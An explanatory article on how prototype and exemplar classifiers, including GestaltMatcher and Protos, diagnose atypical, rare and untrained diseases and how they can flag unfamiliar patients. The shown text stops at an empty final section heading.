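# Prototype and exemplar classifiers on atypical and novel patients

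## How a classifier diagnoses by resemblance, and which patients are unlike its examples

A prototype or exemplar classifier is a computer program that sorts new cases by their resemblance to cases that people have already sorted. In medicine, it compares a patient's photograph, brain recording or list of findings with those of people with known diagnoses, and names the disease that matches most closely. A prototype classifier compares the patient with a summary of each disease, usually the average of its training cases (the diagnosed cases from which the program learned), while an exemplar classifier compares the patient directly with individual cases it has stored. GestaltMatcher, which ranks genetic disorders by comparing a patient's face with the faces of diagnosed patients, is an exemplar classifier.

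Resemblance is a good guide for patients who look like other people with the same disease. But some patients look different from those people, and others have a disease with hardly any recorded cases, or one that the program's developers never included. The diagnosis the program gives each of these patients depends on arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

### Turning a patient into a point

Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel is nearly useless, because a change in lighting alters almost every pixel in a picture of the same face. So a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes on examples) first turns each image or record into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 64 or 1,600 numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the distance between two points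 in either case, subtract the two lists entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Some systems instead use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the lines from the origin to the two points and ignores how long those lines are.

These distances are meaningful only because of how the network was trained. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) describes a training method that many later systems follow. Each round draws some classes at random and splits a few cases of each into two groups. The program averages the embeddings in one group to get a prototype for the class, then computes the probability that the network assigns to the correct class for each case in the other group. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise that probability. After many rounds, cases of the same class lie near each other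 and away from other classes. The procedure uses only classes in the training set, so it gives no reason to expect cases of other classes to land away from the training cases.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both ideas have roots in the psychology of the 1970s, when researchers were asking how people sort things into categories that have no tidy definition. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 ordinary things, twenty from each of six categories such as fruit and furniture. In four categories only one attribute belonged to all twenty members, and in two there was none at all. The categories held together by overlap, in the way that AB, BC, CD and DE form a chain although no letter runs through all of it. The members that shared most with the others were also the ones that people rated as the best examples, or prototypes. (That is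 a broader use of the word than the computed average in a classifier, which other psychologists of the time already had in mind.)

Some diagnoses have the same structure. *Causal Theories of Mental Disorder Concepts* (Ahn and Kim, 2008) cites the DSM-IV-TR, the American psychiatric manual at the time, which required two or more of five symptoms, along with impaired functioning, for a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Two patients could both qualify without sharing a symptom.

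Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new thing by the stored cases it brings to mind, without needing a summary of the category. Their theory multiplies similarities across features. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by s, a number between 0 and 1, then a new item that differs from one stored case in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of s + s³. An item that differs from both cases in two features has a total of 2s². When s is 0.5, the totals are 0.625 and 0.5, so one close match counts for more than two moderate ones, even though the number of mismatches is the same. In four experiments with geometric forms and drawn faces, this theory fitted people's choices better than a class of rival theories that included prototype theory.

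In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky used a version of the exemplar model in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance to separate two judgments. How people classify something depends on relative similarity, meaning how much it resembles one category's cases compared with the others'. Whether it seems familiar depends on its total similarity to everything in memory. He reanalysed an older experiment in which people learned to assign descriptions of strangers to two clubs. People were most confident when classifying the most typical member of each club, which had never appeared in training, but they gave the highest familiarity ratings to descriptions they had seen often. A model with a single adjustable number closely reproduced the order of both sets of ratings, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.94. The distinction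 matters for diagnostic software, which can assign a category with high confidence even when the patient is unlike anyone in its records.

A third account says that people classify by their theories of what causes what. Ahn and Kim asked practising clinical psychologists to draw the relations among the symptoms of various mental disorders, and 97% of the relations they drew were causal or implied causation. The clinicians also gave more diagnostic weight to symptoms that cause other symptoms. When two invented patients met the same number of official criteria, clinicians thought the one with such symptoms was more likely to have the disorder. These findings are based on written descriptions of mental disorders and do not show whether reasoning this way improves diagnosis. In software, the corresponding idea is the causal disease model, which specifies which diseases produce which findings,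 and how often.

### The two rules

Write z for the new patient's embedding and cₖ for the centroid of disease k, meaning the average embedding of its training cases. The prototype rule of Snell and colleagues, with squared distance, gives disease k the probability

P(k) = exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the sum runs over every disease on the program's list. The top of the fraction shrinks quickly as the patient's distance from the centroid grows. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

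The exemplar rule starts from individual stored cases xᵢ:

S(k) = Σ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖), summed over the stored cases of disease k

P(k) = S(k) / Σⱼ S(j)

A stored case at distance 1 adds 0.37 to its disease's total and a case at distance 4 adds 0.018, so about twenty of the distant cases add as much as the near one. The simplest form of the rule skips the sum and picks the disease of the single nearest case. To rank the diseases, the program lists the stored cases from nearest to farthest and keeps only the first appearance of each disease. If the nearest cases have diseases A, B, B, C and B, in that order, the ranking is A, B, C.

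Averaging a disease's cases discards the variation among them. If the disease looks different in infants and adults, its centroid may sit between the two and resemble neither. The nearest-case rule keeps this variation, but a single odd or badly photographed case can decide the answer, and a disease with many stored cases is more likely to have one close to the patient by chance.

Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*, compared exemplar (nearest-case) and prototype (centroid) systems on the same embedding of patients' faces. Both ranked disorders by cosine distance, without the probabilities above. The gallery, or stored collection of diagnosed cases, covered 710 genetic disorders. For disorders in the network's training data, the nearest case gave the right disorder first 38.5% of the time and the centroid 46.3%.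 For disorders with six or fewer patients, which the researchers kept out of training but included in the gallery, the figures were 19.4% and 22.9%. A blend that gave three quarters of the weight to the centroid added less than one percentage point in either group.

Averaging did better overall, and the gains were largest for disorders with few gallery images. But these results are averaged over all test patients, so we cannot tell from them how the centroid did on the patients who looked least like their disorder's average, where one would expect it to do worst.

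### Three kinds of difficult patient

An atypical patient has a disease that is in the training data but presents differently from most cases of it. A patient with a rare disease may be a typical case, but few other people have the disease, so there are usually few training cases. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments use ordinary neural networks and language models, gives a separate formula for each kind of atypicality. The atypicality of an input x is −max log P(x | y), with the maximum taken over the classes y, and it is high when x is unlikely under every class. The atypicality of a class y is −log P(y), which is high when the class is rare. A patient can score high on either measure or both.

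Rarity affects the two rules differently. If a disease has only one training case, its centroid is that case, so anything peculiar about that patient becomes part of how the program represents the disease. Snell and colleagues show that their centroid rule is equivalent to assuming that every class is equally common, so how often a disease occurs doesn't affect the answer. In the exemplar sum, every stored case adds to its disease's total, so a common disease can score higher than a rare one because it has more cases.

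An untrained disease is one that was absent from the cases used to train the system. In an exemplar system, the network's training set and the gallery need not cover the same diseases. Someone can add a single diagnosed patient to the gallery after training, and the system can then name that patient's disease. The systems that Hustinx and colleagues tested could name disorders the network had never trained on in this way, though their first answer was correct only about a fifth of the time. The system cannot name a disease that is also missing from the gallery.

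Classifiers are often not trained on rare diseases, because developers leave out classes that have too few patients to learn from. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) describes this in software that identifies types of epileptic seizure from brain recordings. Earlier projects had dropped some seizure types altogether for lack of patients. The new benchmark uses an ordinary network with a list of outputs, not a prototype or exemplar system, and trains it on four types with at least 12 patients each. It holds back absence, tonic, simple partial and myoclonic seizures to serve as unknown types, although hospitals do see patients with all four.

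### Why the program cannot answer "none of these"

Most diagnostic classifiers are closed-set, meaning they must always answer with one of their listed diseases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this as normal for traditional classification methods. It happens because the denominator in both formulas adds up only the listed diseases, so the probabilities sum to one for any patient, and even an unrelated photograph would get a diagnosis.

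*SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on image recognition, makes a classifier's hidden condition explicit by writing the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of class y given the image x and given that the true class is on the list C. If a program gives psoriasis 90%, then the chance of psoriasis is 90% if the patient has one of the listed diseases. The 90% does not measure the chance that the patient has one of them. An even split is not much more informative, because two diseases at 50% each may mean that the patient has neither, or that the patient has one of them and the picture fits both.

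An extra training class called "other" would need cases that represent every disease left off the list. According to the survey, the range of possible unknowns is very large and hard to generalise to.

The program can instead compute a second number, a score for how familiar the patient looks, and answer "unknown" when the score falls below a threshold. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues use this form of rule. An exemplar system already computes a candidate for the score in the denominator of its fraction, which is the patient's total similarity to all stored cases of all diseases. Nosofsky used this quantity for familiarity. The closed-set rule divides by it, so the rule's output doesn't show how familiar the patient looks.

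### Two diseases on a sheet of paper

In this invented example, an embedding has only two numbers, so every patient is a point on a page. Disease A has three training cases, at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and its centroid is (0, 0). Disease B has three cases close together, at (4, 0), (4.5, 0.5) and (3.5, −0.5), and one unusual case at (1, 3), which pulls B's centroid to (3.25, 0.75), where no actual patient lies. Three new patients now need a diagnosis.

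| New patient | True disease | Prototype rule | Exemplar rule | Distance to nearest stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.5) | B, atypical | A, 71% | B, 74% | 0.5 (a B case) |
| (1, 10) | not known | B, 99.997% | B, 88% | 7 (a B case) |
| (0.5, 0.2) | untrained disease | A, 99.95% | A, 91% | 0.3 (an A case) |

The atypical B patient at (1, 2.5) has a squared distance of 7.25 to A's centroid and 8.125 to B's, so the prototype rule wrongly gives A. The nearest stored case is B's unusual one at (1, 3), half a unit away, and it is enough to make both the nearest-case rule and the exemplar sum correctly give B. The prototype rule would misdiagnose that stored case too, because its squared distance is 10 to A's centroid and 10.125 to B's, even though it was used to compute B's prototype.

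The exemplar sum classifies this patient correctly only if the two diseases have fairly similar numbers of stored patients. If A were a common disease, with ten stored patients at each of its three points, its total would rise tenfold and the sum would give A a probability of 78%. The nearest-case rule would still give B.

The patient at (1, 10) is far from everyone. This might be an extreme form of B, an untrained disease or a spoiled recording, and the program has no way to tell. Yet the prototype rule returns B with near certainty. Snell and colleagues supply the algebra that explains why:

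−‖z − cₖ‖² = −z·z + 2cₖ·z − cₖ·cₖ

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The term z·z measures how far out the patient lies. It is 101 for both A and B, so it cancels in the division. This leaves 0 for A and 10.375 for B, and the gap of 10.375 becomes odds of about 32,000 to 1 in favor of B. The odds depend only on the difference between the squared distances, 101 and 90.625, even though both are enormous compared with those of ordinary patients, who lie about a unit from their centroid. Moving the patient out to (1, 20) would raise the odds further.

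A cutoff can make the program refuse any patient more than 2 units from the nearest stored case. The program then correctly refuses the patient at (1, 10) and accepts the atypical B patient. The same cutoff on distance to the nearest centroid would refuse the atypical B patient, who is about 2.7 units from A's centroid and 2.9 from B's, even though the exemplar rule diagnoses that patient correctly. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020) similarly argues that, in prototype networks for images, using the same radius for every class suits a closed list of classes but is a poor way to detect unknown ones when some classes are more spread out than others.

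No such adjustment helps with the patient at (0.5, 0.2), who looks like an ordinary case of A but has a disease that no one has recorded. The nearest stored case is 0.3 units away. The stored A cases are about 0.7 units from their nearest neighbours, so a cutoff strict enough to reject this patient would also reject every one of them if they came in as new patients. This patient's total similarity is 1.77, about twice the atypical B patient's 0.89. To catch the error, the program would need an embedding that places the new disease elsewhere, or information about the patient that the two coordinates leave out.

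## The case for diagnosing by resemblance

The patient at (0.5, 0.2) got a wrong diagnosis because the program had no case of the right disease. People who favour diagnosing by resemblance would respond by adding such a case. Their argument is strongest for rare genetic disorders, of which there are at least 7,000 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, *GestaltMML*, 2023). Few of these have enough known patients to train a classifier in the ordinary way. In the database that Hustinx and colleagues used for their 2026 comparison, 361 of the 710 disorders had six patients or fewer, and together these disorders accounted for only about a tenth of the patients.

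An ordinary closed-set classifier needs several training patients for every disease, and its developers must retrain it to add a new disease. An exemplar system needs only one diagnosed patient in its gallery to add a disease, with no retraining. It can also show the clinician which earlier patients the new one resembles. Its defenders add that experienced clinicians already diagnose partly by resemblance.

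### What clinicians remember

The claim about clinicians has experimental support, much of it from studies of skin disease. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders after seeing other cases. The doctors did better on a new case if they had already seen one that looked like it. An earlier case of the same disorder that looked different helped less, so the benefit did not come simply from having the disorder in mind. The doctors chose from a list that always included the right diagnosis, so their errors did not come from forgetting the disorder's name. The effect also appeared when the test came two weeks after the first case. It did not depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for alternative diagnoses before choosing.

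An earlier experiment, reported in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988), compared typical and atypical cases. A small group of general practitioners rated how typical various skin slides were. At least four weeks later, they diagnosed 32 slides, half of which they had seen in the first session. They misdiagnosed 46% of the typical cases and 60% of the atypical ones on the new slides, compared with 31% and 48% on the slides they had seen once before. Seeing a slide once helped with both kinds of case, but the doctors were diagnosing from the same picture they had already seen. Recognising a picture is presumably easier than noticing that a new patient resembles an earlier one, so the 1991 experiments are better evidence for diagnosis by resemblance between patients.

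Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that twelve preclinical medical students improved when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, especially when the new case was atypical. Residents benefited from an analytic strategy instead. These results give some support to the idea that remembered cases help with unusual patients, but they also suggest that more experienced doctors can draw on more than resemblance.

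*The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that similarity to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology studies. More recent papers make stronger claims, but about pattern recognition in general, which is broader than remembering one patient. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, from January 2026, describes it as the approach experienced practitioners use most, but also as prone to bias. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, also from 2026, cites research suggesting that skill in classifying skin lesions depends more on pattern recognition than on explicit rules.

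Human memory is not much like a fixed store of past cases, though. In the 1988 study, residents misdiagnosed 44% of slides, general practitioners 33% and dermatologists 14.5%, yet typical slides accounted for about the same share of the errors in all three groups. Norman and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with a theory in which experts consult such a store. Dermatologists have seen far more typical cases than atypical ones, so the store should have helped them most with the typical slides. The researchers suggest that the cases a doctor recalls depend on context, such as which diagnoses the doctor has just made. A program compares every new patient with all its stored cases, which removes that source of error.

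Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts made a significant share of their mistakes on slides that residents found fairly easy. This fits a model in which experts confuse a new case with a similar old one, and a program that diagnoses by resemblance can make the same mistake.

### Protos, an early exemplar system

Programs diagnosed patients from stored cases before neural networks were used to compute the distances between cases. *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases* (Bareiss, Porter and Murray, 1989) describes Protos, an exemplar system for diagnosing hearing disorders. An audiologist taught it by entering cases and explaining how each finding related to the diagnosis and which findings could substitute for one another. Given a new patient, Protos used the findings to list likely disorders, then searched for a stored case that matched well, starting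 with the most typical ones. If no case matched well enough, it reported a failure.

In one example, the Protos program was given a patient with mild hearing loss, a dip in the hearing test at 4 kHz and a history of noise exposure. It had no cases of hearing loss from noise yet. It matched the patient to a person with normal hearing because the patient had all eight of that person's findings, but the patient's three other findings were the ones that mattered for the diagnosis. The audiologist rejected the match and supplied the right diagnosis, and Protos stored the patient as its first case of the disorder. Later the developers entered the same patient into a copy of the program that had been given 175 other cases, and it found a close match with another patient who had hearing loss from noise. Adding the disorder took a short exchange with the audiologist, but it depended on someone noticing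 that the first answer was wrong.

Protos trained on 200 cases from a large clinic, roughly as many as an audiologist sees in graduate school, and kept 120 of them as exemplars. It then correctly diagnosed all 26 test cases. The test was small and covered six of the 24 diagnostic categories. A program with a true error rate of 10% would get a perfect score on it about one time in fifteen. During training Protos was right 82% of the time, but this figure excludes the 24 cases that introduced a new category, which it could not have diagnosed correctly. Counting those as errors lowers the figure to about 72%.

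### How GestaltMatcher ranks disorders

Protos needed an expert to explain what made two cases alike, whereas GestaltMatcher gets its measure of likeness from a neural network trained on photographs. Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues describe how GestaltMatcher grew out of DeepGestalt, an ordinary closed-set classifier for genetic syndromes, in *Improving Deep Facial Phenotyping for Ultra-rare Disorder Verification Using Model Ensembles*. DeepGestalt's developers first trained a network to recognise faces in general, using about half a million photographs of 10,575 people, and then trained it further on photographs of patients to name their syndromes.

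A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer before. The last layer produces one score for each syndrome on the list. To make GestaltMatcher, the developers removed that layer and used the output of the one beneath it, which is 320 numbers for any face. This is the patient's embedding. The program then computes the cosine distance between the new patient's embedding u and each gallery embedding v:

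d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The program then ranks the disorders by their nearest cases.

This can work for a disorder the network never trained on because only the discarded layer was tied to the list of syndromes. The 320 numbers describe the aspects of a face that helped separate the training syndromes, and the network computes them for anyone. If two people with an untrained disorder share unusual features that also helped separate the training syndromes, their embeddings should be close together. This isn't guaranteed, because the network may have learned to ignore the feature that sets a new disorder apart.

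GestaltMatcher's developers introduced it in 2022 and tested it on photographs of 17,560 patients with a total of 1,115 disorders. They trained the network on 299 of the disorders and held back the other 816. With all 1,115 in the gallery, top-10 accuracy (the share of patients whose true disorder was among the first ten suggestions) was 46.9% for trained disorders and 17.7% for untrained ones. A network trained only on ordinary faces scored 29.8% and 11.7%, so training on some syndromes helped the program match patients who had other syndromes. In a separate test on 50 disorders held out of training, accuracy was higher for disorders that specialists judged to have a more distinctive face, but was not clearly related to how common the disorder was.

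Matching by resemblance was less accurate, however, for the 299 disorders the network was trained on. The classifier with its last layer still in place ranked the right diagnosis first 35.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for nearest-case matching. These figures come from an old network, but they show why a developer might prefer an ordinary classifier for diseases with plenty of patients.

In 2023 Hustinx and colleagues replaced the network with more modern face-recognition models. They found that further training on syndromes improved accuracy for those syndromes but did not always help with others, which makes the 2022 result look less general. Their system, GestaltMatcher-Arc, therefore combines two networks trained on syndromes with one trained only on ordinary faces. Each network processes four versions of the photograph (the original, its mirror image and a grey copy of each), and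 the program averages the twelve resulting distances.

### Averages, single cases and a mixture

Besides the embedding, the program needs a rule for turning distances into a diagnosis. In August 2026 Hustinx and colleagues kept the GestaltMatcher-Arc embedding fixed and changed only the rule. Their gallery held about 13,700 photographs of 10,246 patients with 710 disorders. The networks had trained only on the 349 disorders with more than six patients. They kept test patients out of the gallery and averaged accuracy over disorders so that the common ones did not dominate.

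The centroid rule averaged each patient's photographs first and then averaged over patients, so that a person photographed ten times counted no more than anyone else. A third rule mixed the distance to the centroid with the distance to the nearest case:

D = 0.75 × D(centroid) + 0.25 × D(nearest case)

Suppose a patient is 0.60 from disorder A's centroid and 0.55 from its nearest case, while the distances for disorder B are 0.66 and 0.35. The centroid rule picks A and the nearest-case rule picks B. The mixture, which gives the centroid distance a weight of 0.75, comes to 0.5875 for A and 0.5825 for B, so it narrowly favors B because of one very close case. The researchers chose this weight from five candidates, using 1,080 patients kept out of training. All of these patients had disorders that appeared in the training data, so the weight was not tuned for disorders that did not.

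| Rule | Trained disorders, top-1 | Trained disorders, top-10 | Untrained disorders, top-1 | Untrained disorders, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case (exemplar) | 38.5% | 65.5% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| Centroid (prototype) | 46.3% | 73.3% | 22.9% | 45.3% |
| Mixture | 47.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% | 44.4% |

A random guess among 710 disorders would be right about 0.14% of the time, so resemblance clearly works on disorders that were absent from training. But under all three rules, the first answer is right only about half as often as it is for trained disorders. The method also needs a diagnosed case of the disorder in the gallery, which every disorder in this test had.

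The untrained disorders also have the fewest gallery photographs, and accuracy rose with the number of photographs in both groups. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to the missing training and how much to the smaller number of photographs.

The top-10 column may matter more in practice, because Hustinx and colleagues intend the list to help clinicians decide which disorders to review and which genetic tests to order, not as a diagnosis on its own. For a patient with a disorder not used in training, switching from the nearest case to the centroid raised the chance that the right disorder appeared in the top ten by about ten percentage points.

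The researchers explain the centroid's advantage by the way disorders overlap in the embedding. Two photographs of people with the same trained disorder were on average 0.75 apart, compared with 0.80 for the same untrained disorder and 0.97 for different disorders. Distances vary enough that a random pair with different disorders is closer than a random pair with the same untrained disorder about 17% of the time, and closer than a pair with the same trained disorder about 4% of the time. A program that compares a new patient with more than 13,000 photographs will therefore often find someone with a different disorder who is closer than the right match, and a disorder with hundreds of photographs has more chances to produce such an error. The centroid averages a disorder's photographs, which reduces the influence of any single odd one.

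A further test supports this explanation. When the gallery contained only the untrained disorders, nearest-case top-1 accuracy on those disorders rose from 19.4% to 31.2%. When it contained only the trained disorders, accuracy on those barely changed, from 38.5% to 38.9%. Both changes cut the gallery roughly in half, so its smaller size cannot be the whole reason for the improvement. With the full gallery, patients with sparsely represented disorders were being matched to well-represented ones, and the reverse seldom happened.

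Single cases should still matter for disorders that take several recognisable forms, but the evidence is less direct because Hustinx and colleagues grouped disorders by number of photographs rather than by variability. Among trained disorders, the centroid helped most for those with fewer than about 80 photographs. For the disorders with the most photographs, the nearest-case rule gave the best top-5 and top-10 accuracy, and the mixture recovered most of the accuracy lost by using the centroid. A large collection probably includes more of a disorder's forms, so it is more likely to contain a close match for a new patient. In a later analysis of untrained disorders, results kept improving as weight shifted to the centroid, up to using the centroid alone.

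Neither rule works well for a disorder that is both rare and variable. *Comprehensive Assessment of the KDM2B‐Associated Neurodevelopmental Disorder and the 12q24.31 Microdeletion Syndrome* used GestaltMatcher to compare patients with variants in different parts of a single gene. Among seven patients with variants in one part, 97.5% of the pairwise distances fell below the study's threshold for similarity, compared with only 36.4% among four patients with variants in another part. A centroid for the second group would average mostly dissimilar faces, and with only four stored patients, whether a new patient has a near neighbour is largely luck.

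When a new patient had several photographs, Hustinx and colleagues averaged the embeddings before comparing them with the gallery. Under the nearest-case rule, this raised top-1 accuracy for trained disorders from 46.1% to 56.0%. For untrained disorders, top-1 accuracy stayed at 18.5%, although top-10 accuracy rose from 32.6% to 36.3%. Top-1 accuracy for untrained disorders improved only when the researchers also used centroids or the mixture on the gallery side, and it reached 26.7% with the mixture.

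All these centroids come from an embedding that was not trained for averaging. The prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues train the embedding so that an average of a few cases will classify new ones well, which seems well suited to rare diseases. Hustinx and colleagues cite a 2023 attempt to use few-shot training (for classes with only a few examples) on the faces of patients with genetic disorders, but they did not include such a network in their comparison. We therefore can't tell from their comparison whether training for averages would narrow the gap between disorders included in training and those left out.

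### Showing the matches, and adding what a face leaves out

Supporters also value an exemplar system's ability to show the clinician its matches, much as part-prototype networks highlight matching parts of an image. A geneticist who sees that the nearest patient shares only a hairstyle or a head tilt can discount the match. A system that used only centroids would have less to show, because a centroid is an average and not a real patient's face. The mixture still identifies a particular patient.

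A drawback of diagnosing by resemblance is that someone has to store and share photographs of people with rare diseases, who may be easy to identify, so researchers must apply for access to the GestaltMatcher Database. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) proposes federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared network without pooling their photographs. This protects the patients, but it does not by itself let a clinician in one hospital look at a matching patient in another.

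A photograph of the face also leaves out a lot. Wu and colleagues note that it cannot show sleep problems, poor balance or the short stature involved in several syndromes. Their system, GestaltMML, combines the photograph with the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and clinical notes. Across 528 disorders, its top-ranked diagnosis was correct for 72.5% of test images. A version trained with the same photograph for every patient, which therefore had to rely on the text, did only slightly worse.

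GestaltMML's results are good evidence for adding clinical information but weak evidence for diagnosing by resemblance. GestaltMML is a trained classifier, not an exemplar system, and its developers trained it on both rare and frequent disorders, so its results don't show how well it would diagnose disorders it wasn't trained on. General-purpose AI models might be an alternative, but *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (2026) calls it an open question whether they can usefully rank rare diseases from a face alone.

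### Patients whose disease has no name yet

A resemblance system can help even when the gallery has no diagnosed case of the patient's disease, because it can compare undiagnosed patients with each other. If two unrelated people have strikingly similar faces, geneticists can look for a variant that they share. GestaltMatcher's developers simulated this in 2022 with 91 patients from 79 families, whose disorders involved 15 genes. For 26 of the families, the ten nearest photographs included someone from another family with the same disorder. This rose to 40 families when the search included the thirty nearest photographs.

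Researchers now use the method on newly described disorders. *Investigating the neuronal role of the proteasomal ATPase subunit gene PSMC5* reports on patients whose features varied too much for ordinary clinical assessment to give a conclusive diagnosis. The researchers compared 15 of them with 7,459 photographs of people with 449 disorders. For ten of the 15, another PSMC5 patient ranked among the fifty closest matches. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* describes a similar analysis of ReNU syndrome. The researchers excluded the syndrome from the network's training so that any likeness between its patients could not result from the network having learned to group them.

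These matches can suggest a diagnosis but can't confirm it, partly because relatives and people of the same ancestry also look alike, and because every patient has a nearest neighbour even when no true match exists.

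## The case for refusing unfamiliar patients

A nearest-neighbour program can measure how close a patient is to the nearest training case and decline to answer when the distance is too great. People who favour refusal accept that a classifier based on resemblance will misdiagnose anyone whose disease is missing from its training cases. They argue that this does little harm if the program flags such patients as unfamiliar and refers them to a clinician instead of diagnosing them.

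One reason to refuse unfamiliar patients is that uncommon diseases together make up a sizeable share of cases. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used a collection of skin photographs in which the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases and hundreds of others made up the rest. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, found a similar pattern in stomach and colon biopsies, where ten findings accounted for about 90% of cases and 56 diseases, including many cancers, accounted for the rest. Detecting that a patient has none of the common findings seems easier than recognising each uncommon disease, because the program doesn't have to name the disease.

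### Scoring how unfamiliar a patient is

Refusal needs an unfamiliarity score, a number that rises as patients become less like the training data. The cheapest score comes from the classifier's own confidence:

u = 1 − max P(k), with the maximum taken over the listed diseases

This has the same closed-set problem. Under the prototype rule, even the distant patient at (1, 10) in the earlier example would score close to zero.

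An exemplar system can use distance instead. If x₍ₘ₎ is the m-th closest stored case of any disease, the score is

u(z) = ‖z − x₍ₘ₎‖

Setting m to 1 gives the distance to the nearest case. A larger value, such as 10, stops a single odd case from making an unfamiliar patient look familiar, but it also makes patients look less familiar if their disease has only a few stored cases.

A prototype system can measure the distance to the nearest centroid. Plain distance treats every direction alike, although the cases of a disease may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance, which Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, describe as a common choice, allows for this:

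u(z) = minₖ (z − cₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − cₖ)

Here cₖ is the centroid of disease k, and Σₖ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much the disease's training cases vary in each direction and how variation in one direction relates to variation in another. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix in effect divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose the cases of a disease have a standard deviation of 2 from left to right and 0.5 up and down. A patient 2 units to the right of the centroid scores (2/2)² = 1, and a patient 2 units above it scores (2/0.5)² = 16. Both patients are the same ordinary distance from the centroid, but the second is much more unusual for this disease.

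Estimating the table takes a lot of data. For an embedding of 512 numbers, it has 512 × 512 entries, or about 262,000, and a rare disease may have only a handful of patients. Many systems therefore use one table for all diseases, which loses some of the advantage.

Researchers usually compare scores using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

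### An outlier class made from assorted rare diseases

Since no "other" class can include every unlisted disease, Guha Roy and colleagues tested whether a varied sample of rare conditions could teach a network to recognise rare conditions it had never seen. Their system is an ordinary neural network classifier, not a prototype or exemplar system, although they also tried measuring distance to class centres with it.

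They gave the network a separate output for each rare condition in the training data. To score a patient, the program adds those outputs together:

p(out | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over the rare conditions used in training

Suppose the network gives eczema 35%, psoriasis 10% and 68 rare conditions a combined 55%, with none of them above 5%. Eczema is the most likely single condition, but a program that refuses when the rare conditions total more than 50% would refuse here. It would do so even though the patient has none of those 68 conditions, as long as the network spreads enough probability over them.

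Training encourages this with a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) in two parts:

L = −log P(true condition) − λ log P(true side)

The first term rewards the network for predicting the exact condition. The second, weighted by λ, rewards it for correctly predicting whether the condition is listed or rare, even if it predicts the wrong rare condition.

The 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with up to six photographs each from ordinary digital cameras. The classifier's list contained the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases. The researchers divided the other 199 into separate groups for training (68 conditions), tuning (66) and testing (65), so none of the rare conditions in the test set appeared in training. The test set had 1,192 cases of listed conditions and 937 of untrained ones. Because both kinds came from the same collection, the program couldn't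 do well just by detecting a different hospital or camera, as it can in many other tests.

| Score | AUROC on untrained skin conditions |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest class centre | 68.1% |
| Plain confidence | 72.1% |
| One outlier class | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes | 78.3% |
| 68 outlier classes plus the "side" term (λ = 0.1) | 79.4% |
| Average of five varied networks | 83.0% |

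Training on outlier classes clearly helps, and adding more classes increases the benefit. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 rare conditions in training and was still rising slowly with 68. However, the weight on the "side" term, λ, needs careful tuning, because raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on the listed conditions from 74.0% to 50.5%.

The top row is discouraging for prototype systems because distance to a class centre did worse than plain confidence. Guha Roy and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of cases for some of the listed conditions, which made the covariance estimates unreliable. A collection with more patients per disease might give a better result, but nobody has one for rare diseases.

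Even an AUROC of 83.0% means that an untrained case looks more familiar than a listed one about one time in six. When the threshold was set so that the averaged networks classified 95% of one group correctly, they misclassified 61.4% of the other. Detection was better for conditions that dermatologists rated as high-risk if left untreated, with an AUROC of 89.2%, though this rests on 64 cases.

The researchers also assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to the refusal of a patient with a listed condition. The total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the untrained cases. But untrained conditions made up 44% of the test set and only about 22% of the whole collection. A strict threshold helps more when more patients are unfamiliar, so the best setting in a clinic would probably be more lenient.

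### Learning only what is common

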